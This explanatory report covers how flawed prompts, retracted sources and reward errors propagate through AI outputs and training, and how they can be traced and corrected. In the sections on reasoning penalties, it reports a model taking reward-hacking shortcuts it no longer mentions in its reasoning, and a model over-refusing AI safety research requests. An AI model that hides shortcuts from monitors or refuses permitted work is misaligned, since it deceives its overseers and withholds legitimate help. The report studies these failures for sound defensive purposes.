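Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, measured how often these lists are right. Choudhary gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 300 abstracts of cancer papers, 61 of them retracted, and had it build a knowledge graph, a network of facts that an AI agent can search. The graph had 24,381 items of four kinds:

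- 2,784 claims taken directly from the abstracts
- 165 merges, each a decision that different names refer to the same thing
- 21,373 links that follow from the claims and merges by fixed rules
- 59 summaries of groups of related items

Each item came with a list of support sets. For merges and summaries, the model wrote this list itself. Using the lists to decide which items survived a retraction took at most 21 milliseconds for the whole graph.

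Choudhary then audited the lists by showing the model only the surviving evidence and asking it five separate times whether it would still reach its earlier conclusion. An item stood if the model said yes four or five times, fell if it said yes once or not at all, and was otherwise left undecided. One merge kept some evidence from a paper that was still valid, and the model reached the same conclusion all five times. A summary about a protein called AIM2 also had enough evidence left, according to its list, but the model never reached the same conclusion.

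Choudhary audited the lists after removing the 61 retracted papers and, separately, after removing every statement that used an unsound type of relationship, whichever paper it came from. Removing a type of relationship is closer to correcting an instruction, because the damage is spread across all the documents.

| What each list covered | Lists that matched the audit after removing retracted papers | Lists that matched the audit after removing a relationship |
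|---|---|---|
| One merge | 13 of 19 (68.4%) | 22 of 26 (84.6%) |
| One whole summary | 2 of 6 (33.3%) | 8 of 22 (36.4%) |
| One sentence of a summary | 61 of 61 (100%) | 106 of 121 (87.6%) |

Every wrong list for a whole summary led the software to keep a summary it should have deleted. The original prompt asked for the evidence behind each sentence, but the software treated each set of evidence as enough for the entire summary, so evidence for one sentence could keep all the others from being deleted. When Choudhary asked only for sets that supported a whole summary, this error disappeared, but the lists offered so few alternatives that the software would have deleted nearly every affected summary.

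With a separate list for each sentence, the software could remove the failed sentences and keep 33 of the 35 affected summaries. But the summaries went from 181 sentences averaging 16 words to 857 averaging 7, and readers may not want text that choppy. In the complaints example, the planners could do something similar without changing their prose, by listing the sources for each figure in the staffing plan rather than for the plan as a whole.

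### Comparing two complete builds

Choudhary also tried rebuilding everything without the withdrawn sources and comparing the results. This method needs no lists, but it could not show which summaries the retraction had affected. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, counting every item that appeared in only one of them. Leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248. The two builds from the same abstracts had no summaries in common, so a new summary could differ from the old one even if the retraction had not affected it.

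A completely fresh build without the retracted papers should have differed from the original at least as much as two fresh builds from the same papers differ from each other. The lower figure probably reflects Choudhary's software, which stored the model's answers and reused them when a request had not changed. Reusing answers can limit needless changes after an organisation withdraws one source. It helps much less after a prompt correction, because the prompt is part of every request, so every request changes.

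### What the lists achieved, and what the audit could not see

Choudhary ran 300 searches of the graph and counted those with at least one invalid item in the first ten results. Before any cleanup, 32.2% had one. Deleting only the claims taken directly from retracted papers, as current systems do, reduced this to 28.0%. Following all the lists reduced it to 0.8%, and removing every affected summary regardless of its list reduced it to 0.4%. That last method still returned 99.9% of what a perfect cleanup would have.

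A cruder method deleted every item whose list included withdrawn evidence. It left no contaminated searches and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of useful results, so the alternative support sets preserved little extra in this test. They would matter more for something hard to replace, such as the staffing plan.

Choudhary estimates that writing the lists for the whole graph cost about $0.30. That excludes the audit, which an organisation would have to repeat for each new model, prompt and kind of item.

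A serious weakness of the audit is that it tests whether the model would still reach a conclusion, not whether the remaining sources support it. A model may have learned a retracted claim in training and repeat it after the paper is removed. Choudhary proposes having people check the evidence, but nobody has yet done so. The audit also covered only items whose lists included withdrawn evidence. If the model used a retracted paper but didn't list it, the item was not audited or counted towards the 0.4%.

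The summary figures come from small groups, so Choudhary also tried ten random sets of retractions. Lists wrongly kept 41% of summaries and 18% of merges. Lists were also more reliable for merges than for summaries in a graph of 150 US Supreme Court opinions. But the size of the problem depended on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 built the cancer graph, lists wrongly kept only 8% of summaries after the real retractions. All the models came from Anthropic, the collections were small, and the study covered deletions but not corrections or additions.

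### When the definition changes and the records do not

Correcting a prompt changes the rule for handling the customers' complaints but not the complaints themselves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a close equivalent in *MemShift*. They generated a year of emails, calendar entries, tasks and other records for each of 20 invented people. An AI memory then derived 48 facts about each person, six of which depended on the person's own definitions. For instance, an "important contact" was someone with at least a set number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

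In one test, half of the definitions changed while every existing record stayed the same, and the researchers told the memory about the new versions. They had calculated the correct answers beforehand, so they could separate two kinds of failure: not noticing that an item needed updating, and updating it wrongly. For the items whose correct answer had changed,

accuracy = (1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*

Here *m* is the share of changed items that the memory failed to mark for updating, *r* is the share of marked items that it then got right, and *a* is the share of missed items that were right anyway. A missed item can be right if the memory derived a new answer from records that arrived later.

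Suppose the memory misses a tenth of the changes (*m* = 0.1) and 5% of the missed items are right anyway (*a* = 0.05). If it repairs a quarter of the marked items correctly, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.23, or 23%. If it repairs 91% correctly, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.824, or about 82%. Perfect tracing would add only 2 percentage points in the first case but nearly 9 in the second, so better records help little when most repairs fail.

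The two repair rates come from the study's results for facts that depend on definitions. Four small models with downloadable weights each got at most 25% of the changed facts right when they reworked them, while exact rules written by the researchers got at least 91% right. A memory using one of the small models, Qwen3.5-9B, detected nearly every change of definition but got 6.7% of these facts right afterward, compared with 7.5% for a memory that never detected a change.

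Results were much better when the model turned each definition into a short program and ordinary software ran the program on the records. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on all changed items after the definitions changed, including items that did not depend on a definition.

| How the memory worked out a new answer | Without tracking changes | With tracking |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the records again | 26.9% | 27.1% |
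| A program written by the model | 45.0% | 70.4% |
| Exact rules written by the researchers | 64.7% | 91.6% |

The researchers' rules are an upper limit, because they match the rules used to calculate the correct answers. Another weakness, specific to the programs, was that they often returned a value after someone deleted a record, when they should have returned nothing.

Stronger models needed less help. The models normally saw an excerpt of the records, which left out relevant records for some definitions. When the excerpt contained everything relevant, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 94.4% of the changed facts right after a revision of the records, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the exact rules at 91.7%, and Qwen3.5-9B got 36.8%. Giving Sonnet every record raised its overall score from 50.0% to 91.8%, but each answer could require reading more than 44,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Qwen3.5-9B got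 only 7.1% right with every record, so missing evidence was not its main problem.

A company using a current leading model can therefore expect better repairs than the small models produced, if it kept the complete inputs. A program is still the better choice where the corrected instruction is an exact rule. It can find every complaint that lacks an order number, but it can't judge whether an angry message is a genuine complaint or spam. The definitions in MemShift were all one-sentence rules about well-organised records, and real instructions are often vaguer.

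### What citations miss

One tracking method in MemShift relied on the model's citations. It marked an item for updating after a change to a cited record or to another record in the same group, such as an email thread. It also stored the version of the definition, so it caught all 222 changes caused by the new definitions. This is good evidence for storing an instruction's version with every output.

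The same method did worse when later changes were included, missing 32.4% of changed items in the redefinition test and 16.9% after revisions to the records. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant after the model had written its answer. For example, three new meetings can make someone an important contact, but the old list of contacts could not have cited them. Tracking every record in a source, such as the whole calendar, missed at most 0.6% of changes, but it also marked more than 99% of the unchanged items, so the memory redid almost everything.

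The complaints company could have this problem with a weekly report that lists only open complaints. If version 7 wrongly closed a complaint, the report left it out, so no link leads from the corrected complaint to the report. The company would need to record the search that produced the report, such as "all complaints open on Friday", and run it again.

Some effects leave no link. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a saved train recommendation that becomes useless when the group changes its destination, though no later message mentions the train. Its software looks for such effects and has a model check each one. On a test of these cases, it scored between 52% and 89%, depending on the model, compared with 27% to 70% for the best of five other methods. It is a useful supplement to stored links but not reliable enough to replace them.

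### The same request can give different answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but its answers still vary. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), this happens because providers process many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports tests of two older models at temperature zero, with distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Developers cannot choose temperature zero in the latest version of Anthropic's API, which dropped the setting in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model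 deprecations*.

Many of these differences are harmless. A difference matters only if it affects the process that uses the output, as *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues. The complaints company should compare the department each complaint went to, not the wording of the model's explanation.

Borderline complaints are probably the most likely to change department in a re-run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and large for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If version 7 sends a borderline complaint to billing in six runs out of ten, a single run with version 8 that sends it to returns is almost no evidence about the flaw. It also doesn't prove that billing was wrong, so someone still has to read the complaint.

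An answer can be wrong even if five re-runs all produce it. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in each of a set of prompts, and repeated each request several times. For 72% of model-prompt combinations, the runs did not all produce the same list. The most consistent models were not necessarily the most accurate.

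### Models that change or disappear

A re-run is a fair comparison only if the model is still the same, and a model can change while keeping the same name. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. Two providers declined to discuss details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The researchers found no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored.

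One of OpenAI's older interfaces returned a code with each answer, identifying the computer setup that produced it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes over two months in 2026. They found between 37 and 223 different codes for each of six model names, including names with a fixed date. A developer therefore can't use the code to confirm that today's system is the one that produced an old output. A new code doesn't prove that the answers changed, though, since it could reflect different hardware.

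The cause of a single failure is hard to identify. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected that the provider had made an unannounced change, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure.

Sometimes the original model is no longer available for a re-run. Requests to a retired Claude model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, two months after announcing the retirement. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI also scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. A company whose records contain only a prompt's ID from that service needs its own copy of the text.

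These lifetimes are short compared with many investigations. The humanities grants ruling came 13 months after the cancellations, while Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in medical papers and found that in 42% of them, the model had been retired before publication or was due to be retired within two years. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but that doesn't help someone who needs a re-run now. An organisation can avoid the problem by using a model with public weights and saving its own copy.

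Switching to a successor model introduces new errors. Kim (2026) estimates in *When the Model Retires* that 82% of the changes developers made to replace retired models came after the shutdown date. Some replacements rejected the old settings, and some applications failed without an error message. One dog-breed identification app answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Choudhary had a similar accident when software stored a usage-limit notice as the model's answer to 1,123 prompts. Before accepting 20,000 new results, the complaints company should at least check that the share going to each department looks plausible.

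A company that only wants to help customers may not need the old model, because it needs correct decisions and a newer model may make better ones. In MemShift, at least 97% of correct answers stayed correct when Xu and colleagues replaced the model, though most of the failures involved facts that depended on definitions. The old model matters when someone has to show what the flaw caused, for example to decide who should pay compensation. Re-running the cases with a new model and a new prompt can't show this, because either change could explain a different result. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls changing both at once the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change separately first.

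### What many paired runs can measure

A company can measure a flaw's average effect even when single results are unreliable, because random variation largely averages out over many runs. It could run 1,000 randomly chosen complaints under both version 7 and version 8, using the same model, and have staff mark each result right or wrong without knowing which version produced it. Because both versions handle the same complaints, difficult complaints do not favour either one.

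Suppose both versions are right or both are wrong on 910 complaints. On 70, only version 8 is right, and on 20, only version 7 is. The estimated effect of the flaw is

(70 − 20) / 1,000 = 5 percentage points

with a 95% interval of about 3.2 to 6.8 points. The company can be confident that version 7 was worse. But chance may have produced many of the 70 apparent improvements, just as it may have produced the 20 apparent losses. The comparison does not show which of the 70 customers the flaw affected.

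The company should alternate between the two versions during the test, so that a silent change by the provider affects both about equally. If the provider has retired the original model, the test measures the flaw's effect on the successor, and that effect may be different. Anthropic's length limit, though, had a similar effect on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic will not retire either model before February 2027, so developers can still repeat that comparison.

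Large effects are much easier to establish than small ones. Sarkar compared two sizes of an OpenAI model on the same 18 prompts and found the larger one less consistent by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.005). But when Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts to test the ranking of all eight models, the middle four kept their places less than half the time.

Running each version several times on the same complaint gives stronger evidence of whether the prompt caused the error. If version 7 is wrong all five times and version 8 is right all five times, the prompt is the likely cause. If both versions were right only half the time, this pattern would appear by chance in about one complaint in 1,000, or around 20 of the 20,000. The company could therefore run version 8 five times on each closed complaint and accept the result when all five runs agree, provided staff check a sample of such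 results and find them accurate. A person should decide the complaints on which the runs disagree.

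## What if flawed outputs have trained later models?

Re-sorting the 20,000 closed complaints does not correct a new model that the company has already trained on version 7's results. That model may have learned from the 500 or so training examples without an order number to close such complaints, and it might keep closing them even with version 8 as its prompt.

### Why training breaks the trail

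In each training step, software shows the model an example, measures the error in the model's prediction, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error. In its simplest form, one step is

new weights = *w* − η∇*L*(*x*, *w*)

Here *w* is the current weights, *x* is the example, *L* is the error, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

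Unlike the sales in a database total, training steps depend on each other, because each starts from the weights that the earlier steps produced. If example 200 had been different, the weight updates from examples 201 to 5,000 would have been slightly different too. In general, the only exact way to remove the influence of example 200 is to train again without it.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 95 publications on the origins of training data. It notes that a model's weights do not link back to its data, and that no general way exists to erase data from a trained model. Provenance records can therefore show which models trained on version 7's results, but not which of a model's later answers came from those results.

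### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a small flaw in a reward signal affected several models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues to check for those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

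The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

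The prompt was only part of the explanation, because OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the outputs with those words tended to get a higher score from the Nerdy reward.

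OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also spread to responses without it. The company then found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate selected answers. In the feedback loop OpenAI describes, the reward makes the words more common in a model's outputs, some of those outputs become examples to imitate, and training on them makes the words even more common.

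The evidence is better for some routes than for others.

| Route | Evidence | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy prompt | Mentions were concentrated in Nerdy responses, and fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI retired the personality | How much came from the prompt and how much from training with the reward |
| Nerdy reward | Higher scores for creature words on the same task in most datasets | Whether the reward favoured the words or a playful style that often included them |
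| Spread to other responses | During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt | Whether something else raised both, since OpenAI reported no comparison run without the reward |
| Reuse as training data | Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | How much those examples added to the habit |

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Reused outputs could explain this. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly.

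OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Its search had also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter for every creature would have removed sound examples.

These corrections came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. Like the emergency prompt change for the flattering GPT-4o, this did not change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

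The goblin references did little harm, and they were easy to count because the words are rare. If a reward made a model slightly too confident, that overconfidence could spread by the same routes, but there would be no particular word to search for.

### Penalties that reached a model's reasoning

Some flaws also hide the evidence of their effects. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

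According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions over the course of training, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the features are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the omissions.

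The run was small and "not part of any production model", so Google had no released model to correct. Dragan and Popa (2026) present the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A similar error did affect models that Anthropic deployed. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that the code that computes rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and some science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not withdraw Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

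Anthropic also describes an older influence of the same kind. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Even if Anthropic stopped giving new models that incentive, the transcripts could still pass on some of its effect.

This was at least the second separate such accident at Anthropic, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning). The AI safety group estimates that noticing the error in the 4.6 models should have taken a few hours of staff time, and that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

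Redwood suggests reading 100 random samples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of all samples are faulty, the chance that this check finds none of them is about 1 in 4,000. But the earlier accident affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For large-scale testing, Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample and checking whether the reward changes.

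### Is it enough to filter by visible signs?

Filtering works best before training, while the examples are still separate files. OpenAI could filter its data because the word "goblin" is a visible sign of the flaw. Research on subliminal learning suggests that many flaws would pass such a filter. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another model's unrelated outputs. For example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists becomes more likely to name owls as its favourite animal.

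*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) is especially relevant to flawed prompts because it used system prompts to give teacher models their animal preferences. It removed references to the animals from the teachers' outputs, first with fixed rules and then with GPT-4.1 as a judge, and trained student models on 10,000 of the remaining examples for each kind of task. The students still acquired the preferences in all eight new kinds of task tested.

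Even text that contradicts a trait can pass it on. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences. When that animal was the dolphin, training on the paraphrases made student models 19.1 percentage points more likely to choose it if the sentences were unrelated to the preference, and 18.1 points more likely if they contradicted it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models often pick up related traits too, so testing only for the original flaw could miss some of the effect.

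These experiments used harmless preferences, and the evidence is much weaker when the teacher and student are different models. Training a new model on an unrelated model's outputs may therefore be less risky than repeatedly training a model on its own outputs, which is closer to the conditions in which researchers have seen the effect.

A safer filter discards everything made with the flawed instruction, whatever its content. The complaints company would replace all 5,000 examples, not just the 500 that the faulty line obviously concerned. Re-sorting another 4,500 complaints with version 8 takes little effort, but for an AI developer, the same policy could mean throwing away months of mostly sound data.

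Developers can also try to estimate which examples caused the flaw. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this on number lists with three small models in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). Their methods compare how training on an example would change the model's weights with the change that would make the model name the target animal. The closer the match, the more the example probably contributed to the flaw.

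The best of these methods, EK-FAC, gave inconsistent results. Its top-ranked tenth of tokens had as much effect as the whole dataset when the target was dogs and the model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The ranking was much less informative for elephants on the same model. Ranking whole examples rather than tokens hardly worked on OLMo-3-7B, except for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation, so a company would have to test the method on its own model and flaw before relying on it.

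A simpler method usually did better when the researchers filtered individual tokens. It compares what teachers with different preferences would write and excludes from training the tokens where they differ, about 10% of the data. Weckbecker and colleagues note that a defender who does not know an attacker's aim may have no suitable teachers to compare. But a company correcting its own prompt knows what changed, so it could run the original model with versions 7 and 8 and compare their outputs token by token. The study did not test the method on a flawed prompt.

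### Retraining and unlearning

If a model has already learned the flaw, the surest remedy is to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the flawed data entered training, then repeat the rest of the training with clean data. For example, if the flawed data entered a 100-day run on day 70, the developer would repeat 30 days of training, or all 100 if the data had been there from the start.

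Choosing the checkpoint is harder when the flaw came from an earlier model, because the developer needs one from before the new model learned from any of the affected outputs. Retraining also fails if the filter missed part of the flaw, since the model will learn that part again. The complaints company can retrain with little compute because it has only 5,000 examples. Restarting GPT-5.5's large training run to remove the goblins would have been hard to justify when one line in a prompt could suppress them.

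Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this cost by changing a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge or behaviour. Weckbecker and colleagues cite repeated findings that such methods, like safety training, suppress a behaviour without removing the underlying capability. Someone who deliberately trains the model further can easily bring the behaviour back. Models trained on filtered data resist such tampering much better.

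How much that matters depends on the flaw. Nobody is likely to attack a model to restore its habit of mentioning goblins, so suppression may be enough there. But suppression is a poor remedy for private medical records or instructions for making a weapon, which someone might want to recover.

### Tagging data sources during training

Developers could also prepare for a correction by training the model to link its answers to its training datasets. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each dataset a tag and trained the model on two versions of every example. One was the ordinary version, and the other had a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. A developer can later put the marker before any question, and the model outputs the tag of the dataset it associates with its answer.

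Mo and colleagues tried this on two models with 8 billion weights each, using five datasets. Both models gave the right tag for about 96% of new test questions. A separate small model that predicted the dataset did slightly better, at about 98%. DebugLM had a clearer advantage when the answer was a single letter, which left outside methods almost no text to analyze.

A correct tag does not prove that the dataset caused the answer. The five datasets covered different material, including invented authors, medical questions and dangerous knowledge, so the models may have learned to recognise the subject. The goblins would be a harder test, because the habit appeared in answers on many subjects. Proving the cause would require training a model without the dataset and checking whether the behaviour disappeared.

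Developers can also use the tags to block a source. When a dataset's tag came before a question, the models refused nearly every question related to that dataset and almost none of the others. This would be useful for blocking dangerous knowledge, but a complaints model that refused everything associated with version 7 might not sort any complaints.

DebugLM adds work to training, because the model must learn from several forms of each example. The tags did not hurt average scores on ordinary tasks, but Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the dangerous-knowledge questions was 68.3%, compared with 74.9% after the same training without tags. Developers cannot add the tags to a finished model, and Mo and colleagues do not know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. A company could try a coarser approach, with one tag for each prompt version.

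### When further training may be enough

Developers often correct a model by training it on better examples, without tracing anything. Anthropic considers this "entirely reasonable" for simple faults, such as refusing requests that the model should accept. The complaints company could train its model on correctly sorted complaints without order numbers, and these might outweigh the 500 bad examples.

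Anthropic prefers to find the cause of reward errors and subtler problems before fixing them. For example, when a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, the company showed that certain stylistic features of the requests were triggering the refusals. It then corrected an imbalance between the datasets responsible, without training the model on any safety research requests. To do this, the company only had to trace the problem as far as the datasets.

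Redwood Research warns that later training can make a flaw harder to notice while it still affects behaviour. In Google's run, a developer who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The goblin case is weaker evidence against further training. GPT-5.5 used creature words more than its predecessor did, but its training data still contained them, so the case doesn't show what happens once the source is removed.

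A controlled comparison could show whether tracing the examples behind a particular flaw is worthwhile. A developer would train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one with the flawed examples and one without, and then give both the same further training. If the two copies behaved alike afterwards, tracing the examples would have added little. The tests should include the conditions in which the flaw first appeared, without any instruction that suppresses it. Training a third model on the first copy's outputs could also show whether the flaw returns.

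The developer should not use the same tests to design the fix, since a model can learn to pass a test without losing the flaw. Anthropic keeps its main monitoring and audits out of training for this reason. It develops each fix against a small separate test and trains on examples that resemble neither that test nor the main monitoring and audits.

Researchers are also trying to measure how training makes a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait spread. The framework might help a developer tell whether further training is reducing a flaw or only its visible signs.

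The complaints company could afford to train the two copies. For a leading AI model, the second copy could cost as much as the retraining the developer hopes to avoid. Developers would probably have to run the comparison on smaller models, where a flaw may respond differently to further training.
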